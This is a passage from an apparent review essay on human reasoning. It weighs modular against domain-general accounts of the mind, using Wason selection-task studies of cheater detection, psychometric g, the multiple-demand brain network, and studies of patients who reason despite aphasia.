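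Barrett and Kurzban think this last objection fails because modules can select their own inputs, much as enzymes in a cell share one pool of molecules but each binds only to those that fit it. The problem of context is harder. Sperber imagines waking to see that the street is wet. He would normally infer that it has rained, but not if he remembers that the street is washed on the first of every month and that today is the first. He suggests that many small mechanisms compete for limited resources, and that the date and the wet street together make the relevant fact more salient, so no supervising mechanism has to retrieve it. He admits this is a sketch, meant only to show that Fodor has not ruled out every option.

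The same problem affects the Library Model, because a reader who owns the right book still has to find it. Wheeler and Atkinson point out that rules for finding relevant information do not solve this by themselves, since the mind would also need to find the relevant rule. So Fodor's problem is not a reason to prefer either account until one of them solves it.

### The case for general mechanisms

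The arguments above defend general mechanisms against the charge that they would not work. Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, argue that selection favoured them because our ancestors' surroundings kept changing, so a mechanism suited to one habitat would often have become outdated. Pollen records from Europe show repeated switches between moist forest and cold steppe over the past million years, and some swings between glacial and warm conditions took only decades. The largest increases in human brain size coincided with the largest climate swings.

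Chiappe and MacDonald agree that people could not have evolved purely as general problem solvers, but they think evolved motives make general mechanisms workable. A hungry child has a problem to solve and can tell when she has solved it, but she is free to cry, copy her brother or work out how to reach the shelf. Her hunger narrows the search and gives her a standard of success, without a dedicated mechanism for each way of getting food.

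They find something similar in other animals. The biologist Bernd Heinrich hung meat on long strings from a perch, and some of his ravens got the meat by pulling up a length of string, holding it down with a foot and pulling again. Each movement may be innate, but the sequence was new, and Heinrich reported that it appeared suddenly rather than through trial and error. Bird groups with relatively large forebrains produce more new ways of feeding. Observers have seen house sparrows trigger the automatic doors of bus stations and crows use cars to crack nuts.

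These cases show that animals solve problems their ancestors never met, but they are weaker evidence about how the animals do it. A raven that sees the meat rise with each pull has a reason to pull again, so it may need less planning than Heinrich supposed. The link between brain size and invention would also hold if larger brains contained more modules.

### How a modular mind can handle something new

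Chiappe and MacDonald find it difficult to see how modules could solve new problems, since a module connects familiar inputs to ready-made responses. Sperber (2005), in *Modularity and relevance*, distinguishes between a module's proper and actual domains, which answers part of this objection. The proper domain is what the module evolved to inform us about. The actual domain is everything that meets the module's input conditions, because a module cannot check what an object really is. For face recognition, these conditions might include two eye-like patches above a mouth-like one, so its actual domain includes portraits, caricatures and masks as well as the human faces that make up its proper domain.

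Someone who has never seen a carved mask before can tell one mask from another, read a mask's expression and recognise it a month later, even though masks played no part in the evolution of face recognition. A mind made only of modules can therefore be competent in a new domain if that domain contains things that meet the modules' input conditions.

Barrett and Kurzban argue that people drive using mechanisms that evolved for avoiding collisions and play chess using ones that evolved for dealing with rivals. They suggest that reading uses mechanisms for identifying objects. Modules can also work in new combinations. Similarly, the immune system can fight germs that none of our ancestors met, because it makes an enormous variety of cells, each of which recognises one particular molecular shape.

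This could explain chess and driving, but Barrett and Kurzban chose the modules after seeing what people can do. Meeting a module's input conditions also does not guarantee a useful result. When the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues offered people fudge in the shape of faeces, many were reluctant to eat it although they knew it was fudge. An old mechanism produced an inappropriate response to a new object. To become good at a new skill, a person needs either old responses that happen to suit it or a way to select and combine the helpful ones. If one process does this selecting and combining for chess, driving and algebra alike, the mind contains a domain-general mechanism.

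### Is the debate a misunderstanding?

Some evolutionary psychologists want to stop arguing about modules. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) think the two sides misunderstand each other because they describe the mind at different levels. The *intentional* level is the everyday description of a person who sees, wants and decides. The *functional* level has no such person, only mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. The *implementational* level concerns cells and chemistry. Similarly, we can describe vanilla ice cream by its taste or by the structure of the vanillin molecule, and a diagram of the molecule isn't wrong because it leaves out the taste.

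Pietraszewski and Wertz place Fodor's modules at the intentional level. Calling vision encapsulated means that it cannot draw on what "you" know, which assumes a central place where your knowledge comes together. They see no such place at the functional level. Every mechanism takes some inputs and not others, so all mechanisms are equally encapsulated. At this level, the claim that the mind consists entirely of evolved functions, by-products and noise follows from Darwin's theory and should not be surprising.

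Egeland (2024), in *Making sense of the modularity debate*, accepts that some people have talked past each other but denies that this explains the whole dispute. Many writers on both sides, including several whom Pietraszewski and Wertz cite, use "module" to mean a domain-specific mechanism, an idea that makes sense at the functional level and needs no central "you". How broad a range of information each mechanism handles is then a question of fact. It cannot be settled from Darwin's theory, because nothing in the mathematics of selection implies that mechanisms must be narrow. Egeland also notes that Fodor himself can be read as working at the functional level and doubting that a description at that level could ever be complete.

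Egeland is right, because two people could agree on every definition and still disagree about whether the same mechanism is used to detect cheating and to check a proof. But the question is less precise than it sounds, because how broad a mechanism is depends partly on how we describe its task. Wheeler and Atkinson say that a crab's shell is general if we count each kind of attack as a separate problem, and specialised if we count defence as one problem. We can still ask whether one mechanism handles a wider range of tasks than another, and whether two tasks that look unrelated use the same mechanism.

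### What each view predicts about transfer

If reasoning depends on domain-specific modules, transfer should be patchy. People should do well at a new task when its materials meet the input conditions of a suitable module, and much worse at a task with the same logical structure whose materials do not. Practice should help mainly with tasks that use the same modules, even if schools teach them as different subjects.

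According to the Library Model, people reason about every subject with the same machinery, and their performance varies because they know more about some subjects than others. If so, someone who is poor at a new kind of problem should reason about it as well as she does about anything else once she has the right knowledge. What she learns about one field should help in another only where the same facts or principles apply.

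If Chiappe and MacDonald are right, people should be able to make some progress, slowly and with effort, even on problems that suit no module and that they know little about. Anything that ties up working memory should make new problems harder in every field, and people who are good at one kind of new problem should tend to be good at others. Egeland likewise suggests using the correlations among test scores to compare general and modular theories, although such correlations could also arise if health or schooling affected many modules at once. None of this implies that practice in one field will raise performance in the rest, which would require practice to improve the general mechanism itself and not just add to what a person knows.

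The modular view of reasoning and the Library Model both predict that people will reason better about some subjects than others. They differ over whether people follow different rules for different subjects or the same rules with different information. An experimenter can look for this difference by keeping the logic of a problem fixed and changing its subject.

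## Does human reasoning depend on its subject matter?

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that experimenters can rewrite for almost any subject without changing its logic. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The sides facing up show A, K, 4 and 7. The experimenter claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other, and asks participants which cards they must turn over to check.

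Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The cards to turn over are therefore the A, which may have an odd number on the back, and the 7, which may have a vowel. The K doesn't matter, because the rule covers only vowels. Neither does the 4, because either a vowel or a consonant on its back would fit the rule. Logicians write such a rule as "If P, then Q". Here P is a vowel and Q is an even number, so the right choice is P and not-Q. The same choice would be right if P were "the patient has a fever" and Q were "the nurse has called a doctor".

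Most people get this wrong. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a 2021 paper, only five of the first 128 students Wason tested chose the A and the 7. Almost half chose the A and the 4, and a third chose the A alone. In studies using rules about letters and numbers, or about ordinary matters of fact, usually between 5% and 30% of people answer correctly.

Richard Griggs and James Cox of the University of Florida got a very different result in 1982. According to the magazine Nautilus, their participants imagined being police officers looking for underage drinkers in a bar. The rule was that anyone drinking beer had to be over the legal age. Suppose the cards represent four customers and show "beer", "cola", "25 years old" and "16 years old". The officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Those are the P and not-Q cards, and 75% of participants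 chose them.

Psychologists call such differences content effects. Griggs and Cox explained the one they found by memory. Their students had probably seen underage drinkers, so they could easily think of a case that broke the rule, whereas nobody has memories of vowels with odd numbers behind them. If familiarity were the whole explanation, content effects would come from differences in experience, and people would not need a special mechanism for any subject.

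### Bargains in invented cultures

Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, started from the result in evolutionary theory that trading favours can evolve only if individuals notice when others take a benefit and give nothing in return. She therefore expected people to have a mechanism for detecting cheats. It should work on any rule that makes a benefit conditional on a cost or requirement, even an unfamiliar one. She called such rules social contracts.

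To test this against the familiarity explanation, she made up rules for invented cultures. One was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava was a benefit that the tribe rationed, and a man needed the tattoo to qualify for it. In another, the rule was only a description, and tattooed men ate cassava perhaps because they lived where it was easy to get. A second rule, about antelope meat and ostrich eggshells, also came in both versions. Each participant saw one rule as a bargain and the other as a description.

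Of 24 Harvard undergraduates, 75% chose P and not-Q when the rule was a social contract and 21% when it was a description. Cosmides then tested 24 more students with a private deal between two people in place of the tribal law, and the figures were 71% and 25%. Both groups also did better on these unfamiliar social contracts than on a familiar kind of rule about which transport people take to which city, which 46% of the first group and 38% of the second got right. Familiarity made little difference even for social contracts, since 78% of a similar group at Harvard solved the familiar drinking-age problem.

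The results so far could mean only that the students reasoned more logically about bargains. Cosmides tested this by switching the two halves of the rule, so that a man with a tattoo eats cassava. Logically, only a tattooed man who eats no cassava would now break the rule, but the cheat is still the man who eats cassava without a tattoo. The table gives her results for the two versions of the tribal laws, with 24 students in each group.

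| | If he eats cassava, he must have a tattoo | If he has a tattoo, he eats cassava |
|---|---|---|
| Logical choice (P and not-Q) | Eats cassava; no tattoo | Has a tattoo; eats no cassava |
| Choice that would expose a cheat | Eats cassava; no tattoo | Eats cassava; no tattoo |
| Students making the logical choice | 75% | 4% |
| Students making the cheat-exposing choice | 75% | 67% |

When the rule described a private deal, 75% of students looked for the cheat in the switched version and none made the logical choice. Cosmides concluded that people reason about exchange with a specialised mechanism, whose answers agree with logic when the benefit comes first in the rule.

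The students may still have been reasoning logically, if they took the switched rule to mean that tattooed men *may* eat cassava and others may not. On that reading, a tattooed man who eats something else breaks no rule, and the students chose the right cards. Cosmides agrees that people silently add "may" and "must" where appropriate, and she attributes this to the same specialised mechanism. They could also do it using general knowledge about how bargains work, just as they would use general knowledge to interpret any sentence. In both cases, the students used the subject matter to work out what the rule meant before they could apply logic to it.

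People also choose different cards depending on whose side they take. Gigerenzer and Hug (1992), in *Domain-specific reasoning*, used rules that either party could cheat on, such as "an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week". Someone taking the employee's side should look for people who worked at the weekend and got no day off (P and not-Q), while someone taking the employer's side should look for people who took the day off without working at the weekend (not-P and Q).

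Across six studies of this kind, including theirs, 48% of 412 people in the first role chose P and not-Q, and 3% chose not-P and Q. Among about 380 people in the opposite role, the figures were 4% and 45%. Both groups read the same sentence, so a theory that people simply apply formal logic to it cannot explain the reversal. Gigerenzer and Hug also found that people did much worse with a social contract when asked to find out whether the rule was in force rather than to catch someone breaking it.

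### Is cheater detection universal and separate?

Harvard students might have learned to watch for cheats from their experience of schools and shops. Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002), in *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange*, therefore gave the task to 21 Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in a roadless part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The participants could not read, so each card had photographs behind two small doors, one of which was open.

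On a standard social contract, 18 of the 21 Shiwiar chose the card for someone who had taken the benefit, and 18 chose the card for someone who had not met the requirement. On a switched social contract, 18 chose the first card and 17 chose the second. In the comparable Harvard experiments, between 75% and 92% of students chose each of these cards. When the rule was only a description, 11 of the 21 Shiwiar chose the not-Q card, which people usually overlook.

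These scores are for single cards. The Shiwiar did less well on the puzzle as a whole because between 6 and 10 of them also chose each card that could not expose a cheat, which the Harvard students almost never did. Sugiyama and colleagues suggest that people learn in classrooms to ignore interesting information, such as who has been generous to whom, and that is plausible. The results make it unlikely that people need schooling or a market economy to learn how to look for cheats. They don't show that the skill is inborn, because people exchange favours in every society and every child has the chance to learn what cheating is.

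The best evidence that the skill depends on a separate mechanism comes from R.M., a man who had a bicycle accident in 1974, at the age of 25. It damaged the underside of his frontal lobes and the front of his temporal lobes, and on both sides it cut off the amygdala, which helps people judge others, from its main source of input. Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002), in *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange*, compared him with 37 people without brain damage. Some of the rules they tested were social contracts, and others were precautions, such as a rule that anyone who works with toxic chemicals must wear a safety mask. People without brain damage did about equally well on both, averaging 70% on social contracts and 71% on precautions. R.M. got 70% of the precautions right but only 39% of the social contracts (7 out of 18).

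Two other patients, whose damage overlapped with R.M.'s, did about equally well on both kinds of rule. One scored 83% on social contracts and 85% on precautions, and the other got everything right. R.M.'s mistakes were also not concentrated on the problems other people found hardest. His family said he did not realise when someone was taking advantage of him.

R.M.'s scores are hard to explain if people use one mechanism for all rules about what they must do. But he is a single patient, and Stone and colleagues say that finding someone with the opposite pattern would considerably strengthen the case for separate mechanisms. He also had trouble noticing when a remark was tactless and recognising words for mental states. Cheating is usually intentional, whereas a chemist without a mask may have forgotten it, so R.M. may have lost some of his ability to think about other people's intentions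 rather than a mechanism dedicated to detecting cheats. On Samuels's Library Model, he could have lost knowledge about exchange while his general reasoning stayed intact.

If cheater detection is a separate mechanism, it should also need little working memory. Three experiments in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* (2013) fit this prediction. People with less cognitive capacity did as well as others on rules that were social contracts, and occupying people's memory with a second task did not lower their scores. Both factors affected scores on other rules. But people can also do well-practised things, such as driving a familiar route, while their minds are busy, so a skill that takes little effort may be learned rather than evolved.

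### Explanations without a cheater mechanism

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general patterns, called pragmatic reasoning schemas, for reasoning about certain types of situation. The permission schema has four rules: if you take the action, you must meet the precondition; if you don't take the action, you need not meet the precondition; if you have met the precondition, you may take the action; and if you have not met the precondition, you must not take the action. In the standard task, the first rule leads people to check the P card and the last leads them to check the not-Q card. The schema need not be innate, because permissions are common enough in everyday life that a general learner could pick it up from them.

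Cheng and Holyoak tested this with a rule that sealed letters must carry a 20-cent stamp, and another about which diseases an immigration form must list. When they explained the purpose of the rules, 85% to 90% of people chose P and not-Q, compared with 55% to 60% when they did not. They then removed nearly all the content, leaving only a regulation that one must meet precondition "P" before taking action "A". On this version 61% answered correctly, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. This is evidence for schemas, because people could reason about permission with almost no subject matter.

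Cosmides replied that permission usually implies a benefit, since nobody asks permission to do something they don't want to do. To test a permission rule without a benefit, she used a regulation that students at a certain high school must live in a certain town. In one version, the school was good to get into and living in the town was a drawback. In the other, neither the school nor the town was better than the alternatives, and the school board needed people to follow the rule so that it could send the right number of teachers to each school. With 20 Stanford students in each group, 75% chose P and not-Q in the first version and 30% in the second.

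This is strong evidence against a schema that covers all permissions equally. But the stories also differed in that one hinted that people had cheated on purpose and the other that someone had made a mistake. Precautions are also a problem for Cosmides's theory, since people reason just as well about them even though they have nothing to do with exchange. She and her colleagues have proposed a second specialised mechanism, for hazards. That would explain R.M., but the more mechanisms researchers add to cover the rules people find easy, the less each successful result supports the original theory.

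Sperber advocates massive modularity, but he doubted that the task reveals a cheater mechanism. In 1995 he, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued that people solve it mostly by understanding what the experimenter has said. They work out what would follow from the rule and stop as soon as something seems relevant, meaning informative enough to be worth the effort. The rule about vowels first brings to mind a card with a vowel and an even number, so they choose the A and the 4. "Underage drinker", by contrast, is a familiar idea that describes a case of P and not-Q, and it is obvious why anyone would care about it.

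It follows that an experimenter should be able to make the task easy without using a rule that someone could cheat on, by making the counterexample easy to think of and worth finding. In one experiment, the cards had only numbers and letters, but participants were told that a machine had been misprinting them and that a repairer claimed to have fixed it. More than half chose correctly. So people can do well without a social contract, although they may still use a special mechanism when the task involves one.

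Fodor (2000), in *Why we are so good at catching cheaters*, objected to the comparison itself, arguing that a rule about what people must do has a different logical structure from a statement about what is the case. A vowel with an odd number on the back proves the statement about the cards false, whereas a 16-year-old with a beer breaks the drinking law without making it false. Someone checking the law can take it for granted and look for people who break it, while someone checking the statement has to work out what would count against it. If these are different tasks, people may do better on one for reasons unrelated to its subject matter.

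That could explain part of the difference between the drinking-age problem and the letters-and-numbers problem. It cannot explain the difference between the two high school stories, since both used the same rule about what had to happen. Cosmides and Tooby made a similar objection in their reply, calling Fodor's description of their experiments a "fundamental factual error". Cosmides had also asked people to look for violations in every problem, including those where the rule was only a description.

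Marco Ragni, Ilir Kola and Philip Johnson-Laird later tried to settle the matter by pooling 228 experiments. According to Khemlani's summary, *50 years of the selection task* (2018), they concluded that people use two processes. By intuition, people picture a case that fits the rule and choose the cards that match it. If they deliberate, they think of cases that would break the rule and choose the cards that might reveal one. Certain subjects and instructions make these counterexamples easier to think of. On this theory, cheating is one of many subjects that help, and people reason in the same way whatever the subject.

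The pooled results fit this theory better than most of its rivals, but they have not ended the dispute. Critics whose paper is quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020) objected that different settings of the model could fit the same data equally well, and that it often failed to fit the data at all. They thought psychologists were still far from a "much-needed theoretical winnowing". *A summary of 16 theories of the selection task* includes accounts based on logic, probability and rules of thumb, as well as specialised mechanisms. People probably do well whenever a counterexample is easy to think of and worth looking for, as with cheats, hazards and misprinted cards. R.M.'s case is the main reason to think that they also have a specialised mechanism for exchange.

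### How far does success on one problem carry over?

Content effects do not show whether people who have just solved the drinking-age problem can apply the same reasoning to other problems. Cox and Griggs tested this in 1982 with a rule that anyone wearing blue must be over a certain age. Only 25% of people got it right when it came first, but many more did when it came after the drinking-age problem. Cosmides suggests that they now thought of wearing blue as a privilege of age, like drinking beer. However, solving the drinking-age problem did not help them with an abstract rule that shared only its logic, as we would expect if they had solved the drinking-age problem by thinking about drinkers rather than logical form.

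Teaching people logic does little to change this. Cheng, Holyoak and two colleagues reported in 1986 that students who had taken a one-semester logic course improved by only about three percentage points. A short lesson on how obligations work helped more, on rules that people could interpret as obligations. Logic lessons did help when the teacher also showed students how to apply the principle to examples of the card task. Evidently, the students could understand the rule of inference but lacked the habit of seeing where it applied.

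Feedback also helps. In 1970 Johnson-Laird and Wason had people make a series of choices between Q and not-Q items, and after each choice showed them what went with the item. Nearly everyone began by choosing Q items, but they soon saw that only not-Q items could prove the rule wrong, and in the end they all chose all the not-Q items. The task involved no bargain or hazard, so whatever mechanism they used was not limited to those subjects. This fits Chiappe and MacDonald's view that people can make slow progress on problems that suit no module. People can apply the abstract rule to unfamiliar material, but most do so only with a helpful subject, worked examples or feedback.

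## Is there a general-purpose reasoning system in the brain?

The card task shows that people reason better about some subjects than others, but it doesn't show whether one mechanism helps them with many kinds of problems. Psychologists have looked for such a mechanism in people's scores on many different tests, and neuroscientists have looked for brain regions that many different tasks depend on.

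### The general factor

People with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at arithmetic, at puzzles about shapes and at remembering digits. This pattern of positive correlations among mental tests is one of the most replicated findings in psychology, according to *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*. The British psychologist Charles Spearman described it in 1904 and attributed it to a single ability that contributes to performance on every test.

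Spearman's method, factor analysis, looks for a small number of unmeasured quantities that would produce the observed correlations. The general factor, *g*, is the one that all the tests share. Later researchers added narrower factors below it because some kinds of tests, such as verbal ones, correlate especially closely with each other. Researchers still disagree about what *g* measures. Spearman thought it was a kind of mental energy, and others have proposed mental speed, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations in the Positive Manifold?* recounts.

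But tests can share a single factor without depending on a single ability. Suppose four tests draw on six small mental processes, and a person's score on each test is the sum of how well three of them work.

| Test | Processes it uses |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | a, b, c |
| Arithmetic | a, d, e |
| Shape puzzles | b, d, f |
| Digit memory | c, e, f |

If the processes vary independently and by the same amount, the correlation between two tests is the number of processes they share divided by the number each test uses. Any two of these tests share one of their three processes, so every pair correlates at 1/3. Factor analysis will find one general factor that fits the scores perfectly and correlates with each test at about 0.58, even though no process contributes to more than two of the tests.

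Suppose instead that one process contributes to all four tests, and that each test also uses two processes of its own. Any two tests still share one process out of three, so every pair still correlates at 1/3. Only the second mind has a general mechanism, but nobody could tell that from the correlations.

The first mind is a small-scale example of Godfrey Thomson's 1916 sampling theory, in which any two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same elementary processes. The correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one process, but *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that this seems impossible.

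Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen each other as they develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more from an arithmetic book. In a very simplified version, two abilities begin uncorrelated, and each ends up as its own starting level plus half of the other's. They then correlate at 0.8, even though nothing else influenced both. Mutualism implies some transfer during development, since the correlations arise only because growth in one ability causes growth in another.

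Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory descends from Thomson's. A typical test question requires several processes, some specific to words or shapes and others domain-general, such as keeping attention on the task. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question. But tests involve the domain-general processes more often than the specific ones. According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, a person can compensate for a weak verbal process with other verbal processes, but cannot compensate for one weak general process with another. Someone who is easily distracted will therefore lose marks on almost everything. This would explain why working memory correlates so strongly with fluid intelligence.

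So *g* is compatible with one general mechanism, a few, or none. Because it reflects only differences between people, it would not reveal a mechanism that worked equally well in everyone.

### A network for difficult tasks

Functional MRI scanners track the oxygen in blood, which shows roughly where brain cells are active. In one common experiment, people in the scanner try to remember which squares of a grid lit up, sometimes four and sometimes eight. The harder, eight-square version produces more activity in regions of the frontal and parietal lobes (behind the forehead, and towards the top and back of the head) on both sides of the brain.

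The same brain regions respond to hard versions of very different tasks. Evelina Fedorenko, John Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher showed this in 2013 with seven tasks, which included arithmetic and remembering words. They located the regions separately in each person, since averaging many brains can make neighbouring regions look like one. In 2020 Moataz Assem and colleagues used scans of 449 people to map the regions more finely, and found a core of ten areas in each half of the brain. Duncan had named these regions the multiple-demand network. *The role of domain-general cognitive control in language comprehension* lists several other names for it, including the "cognitive control network".

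Duncan's theory of what the network does began with the paradox that people with frontal lobe damage often had normal IQs, even though many scientists regarded the frontal lobes as the seat of intelligence. According to *Binet's Error*, he pointed out that IQ tests partly measure what people have already learned. He thought the frontal lobes matter when people have to set goals for a new task and keep to them. In one of his experiments, pairs of letters and digits flash past, and people have to read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits, and switch sides when they see a cue. Patients with frontal damage often fail to do part of this, even though tests confirm that they understand and remember the instructions.

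People without brain damage make similar mistakes, especially if they score low on fluid intelligence, and they make more as the number of rules grows. According to *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, even a rule they know does not currently apply can make them worse at following the others. Their difficulty seems to be picking out the part of the task that matters now.

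Duncan therefore proposed that the network breaks a task into parts and directs attention to what each part needs. He and three colleagues tested this in 2017 with matrix puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. The pictures varied in several ways at once, such as shape and shading. People with low fluid intelligence did badly, but nearly everybody could solve the puzzles when the experimenters laid them out one feature at a time. This suggests that the low scorers could do each step but had trouble dividing the puzzle into steps.

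Cooking and algebra both require people to divide their work in this way, so a mechanism that did it would be domain-general and would not need information specific to either subject.

One objection to this account is that the network may respond to effort rather than solve problems. *Naturalistic spatial education engages distinct neural processes for mental rotation, cognitive load, and linguistic demands* raises this objection and notes that researchers define the network by comparing hard tasks with easy ones. A response to effort alone could produce the same difference, just as people's pupils widen when they do difficult sums, even though pupils play no part in the calculation. To find out whether people need the network to solve problems, researchers have to test people who have lost part of it.

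### What happens when the network is damaged

*The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, 2018) reports on 80 people who had suffered damage to a limited part of the brain at least two years earlier. A 2010 analysis of the same patients had linked damage in multiple-demand regions to lower fluid intelligence. But some language regions lie right beside the multiple-demand regions, so damage to language regions could have been the cause.

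To separate the two, the researchers scanned people without brain damage (63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network) and calculated how likely each point in the brain was to belong to each network. They used these results to estimate how much of each network a patient had lost. They also estimated how well the patient would have done on two sets of puzzles before the injury, using age and a reading test that brain damage usually affects little.

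Patients who had lost more of the multiple-demand network had fallen further below their expected scores (*r* = −0.30), while damage to the language network made no clear difference (*r* = 0.04). But on a test of producing as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, damage to the language network predicted lower scores (*r* = −0.28) and damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

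This is better evidence than scans of activity, and it counts against the idea that the network only registers effort. But the correlation is modest. At −0.30, it means that damage to the network accounts for about 9% of the variation in how much the patients had lost, though the estimates of their earlier ability were rough, which would weaken any correlation. The study also excluded patients with obvious aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, so it provides little evidence about the most severe language loss.

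A larger study has since cast doubt on the role of the parietal regions. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) recruited 247 patients with damage on one side of the brain. In their analogy test, people chose which of two sets of coloured numbers followed the same rule as a third. In their deduction test, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two comparisons, such as who is braver than whom. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for people without brain damage and for patients whose damage was mainly in one area. "Posterior" covers everything behind the frontal lobes.

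| | No damage | Posterior | Left frontal | Right frontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 79% | 77% | 73% | 63% |
| Deductions | 83% | 79% | 76% | 68% |

Patients with posterior damage did about as well as people with no brain damage. Those with right frontal damage did worst, but on deduction they did reliably worse than the left frontal group only when the comparisons in the problem did not determine the answer. Mole and colleagues also found that largely the same right frontal areas mattered for analogies, deductions and a standard matrix test of fluid intelligence. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 people without brain damage on the matrix test, and found lower scores only after frontal damage, mainly on the right.

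Both sets of results suggest that different reasoning tests rely on a common mechanism, but they differ on how much of the brain it occupies. Mole and colleagues suggest that people need the right frontal areas to keep several new things in mind at once, which is a narrower role than Duncan gives the multiple-demand network. It is still unclear whether reasoning depends on the parietal part of that network. Many of the patients with posterior damage had it in the temporal or occipital lobes, outside the network, so their good average score does not show that the parietal part is unnecessary. However, the finer mapping also showed that posterior areas contributed very little.

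Solving practical problems takes more than fluid intelligence. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier findings that loss of fluid intelligence predicts how badly patients do on several standard laboratory tests of cognitive control, but not on a task closer to everyday life.

### Can people reason without language?

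Many philosophers have thought that language makes human thought so flexible. Chauncey Wright, in his review of Wallace, suggested that the brain power behind language also made philosophy possible. If people reasoned in sentences, the general-purpose reasoning system might be the language system.

People with severe aphasia provide the best test of this. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men still understood that reversing the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer, and they could still solve sums with brackets, which are nested much like one clause inside another.

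In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this to logic by testing two people, S.A. and G.S., whose strokes or other injuries had destroyed much of the left side of the brain around the language areas. Neither could reliably tell "the diver splashed the dolphin" from "the dolphin splashed the diver." In one task, they saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule and apply it to new lists. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, which was within the normal range. On matrix puzzles they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their ages. The McGovern Institute's *Separating logic and language* adds that the patients could explain the rules with gestures or a sketch.

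Brain scans of people without aphasia support the same conclusion. In Kean and colleagues' experiments, the language network responded strongly to sentences. It responded only slightly more when people had to discover a rule about lists than when they applied one, and no more to hard matrix puzzles than to easy ones. Earlier scans had shown that arithmetic and computer code draw on the multiple-demand network rather than the language network, and scans of mathematicians show a similar pattern. Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed much of this evidence in 2024 and concluded that language is mainly a tool for communication, not for thought.

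Several findings seem to suggest that reasoning depends on language. Patients with worse aphasia often do worse on other tests, and repeating words aloud can make people worse at a task that involves no words. Kean and colleagues reply that a large stroke often destroys neighbouring regions with different functions, and that any second task is a distraction. To show that words matter, an experiment would have to find that a verbal distraction impairs performance more than an equally difficult non-verbal one. These replies are reasonable, and two patients who reason well without grammar are more informative than many who have lost both abilities, though two is a small sample.

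*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* is a more direct challenge. The study found that when people who grew up using sign language did a reasoning task, they showed activity in left-hemisphere areas that include language regions. Group maps like this can be misleading, because language and multiple-demand regions are close together and their positions vary from person to person.

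The linguist Noam Chomsky would object to this question's framing because, as *Crossing the Rubicon* explains, he holds that language is at root an inner system for building thoughts, which speech only expresses. On that view, S.A. and G.S. might have lost the means of expression but kept the inner system. But they also failed to understand grammar, so the inner system would have to survive damage that stops people from using grammar to speak or understand. It is hard to see what injury could then count as evidence against the theory.

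All of these adults had spoken for decades before their injuries, so their cases cannot show whether a child could learn to reason without language. *Language may indeed influence thought* cites evidence that children come to understand false beliefs partly through words such as "think" and "know", and through the conversations and stories in which they hear them. Kean and colleagues accept that language can help people acquire logical ideas, but they claim that adults do not need language to use those ideas.

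### Does logic have regions of its own?

The scans also gave a surprising result about the multiple-demand network. Participants judged two kinds of argument. An example of the easier kind is "If the block is large, it is blue. It is large. So it is blue." An example of the harder kind is "If the block is large, it is blue. It is not blue. So it is not large." People miss this second inference in Wason's task when they leave the not-Q card unturned.

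People made more mistakes on the harder arguments and took longer over them, but the multiple-demand network was no more active. It did respond more when they had to discover rules about lists or solve hard matrix puzzles. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the network does all our reasoning. It is equally hard to reconcile with the view that the network merely registers effort, since the harder arguments took more effort.

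Other frontal and parietal areas responded to the harder arguments instead. *The Language of Thought is not Language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2024) identified two areas in the left frontal lobe. *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (October 2025) describes a network of frontal areas that is separate from the multiple-demand network. These areas respond to deduction, rule discovery, matrix puzzles, multiplication and division. The paper suggests that the network may be an adaptation found only in humans, though brain scans of living people cannot show that natural selection favoured it.

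This network seems specialised for a kind of operation rather than a subject. Half of the arguments in the 2026 study used invented words, as in "if the tep is ag", and the language areas responded to these much as they did to real words, perhaps because people treated both as placeholders. The network is domain-general as this report uses the term, since the arguments can be about anything, although Barrett and Kurzban would call it a module. The brain may therefore have at least two general systems for reasoning, one that organises the steps of a new task and one that works on abstract relations.

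It is not yet clear how this fits with the results of Mole and colleagues, who found that deduction was most impaired in patients with damage to the right side of the brain. Their test used comparisons between people instead of "if" statements, and they accept that the left frontal lobe may be necessary for other kinds of deduction.

### Physics and other minds

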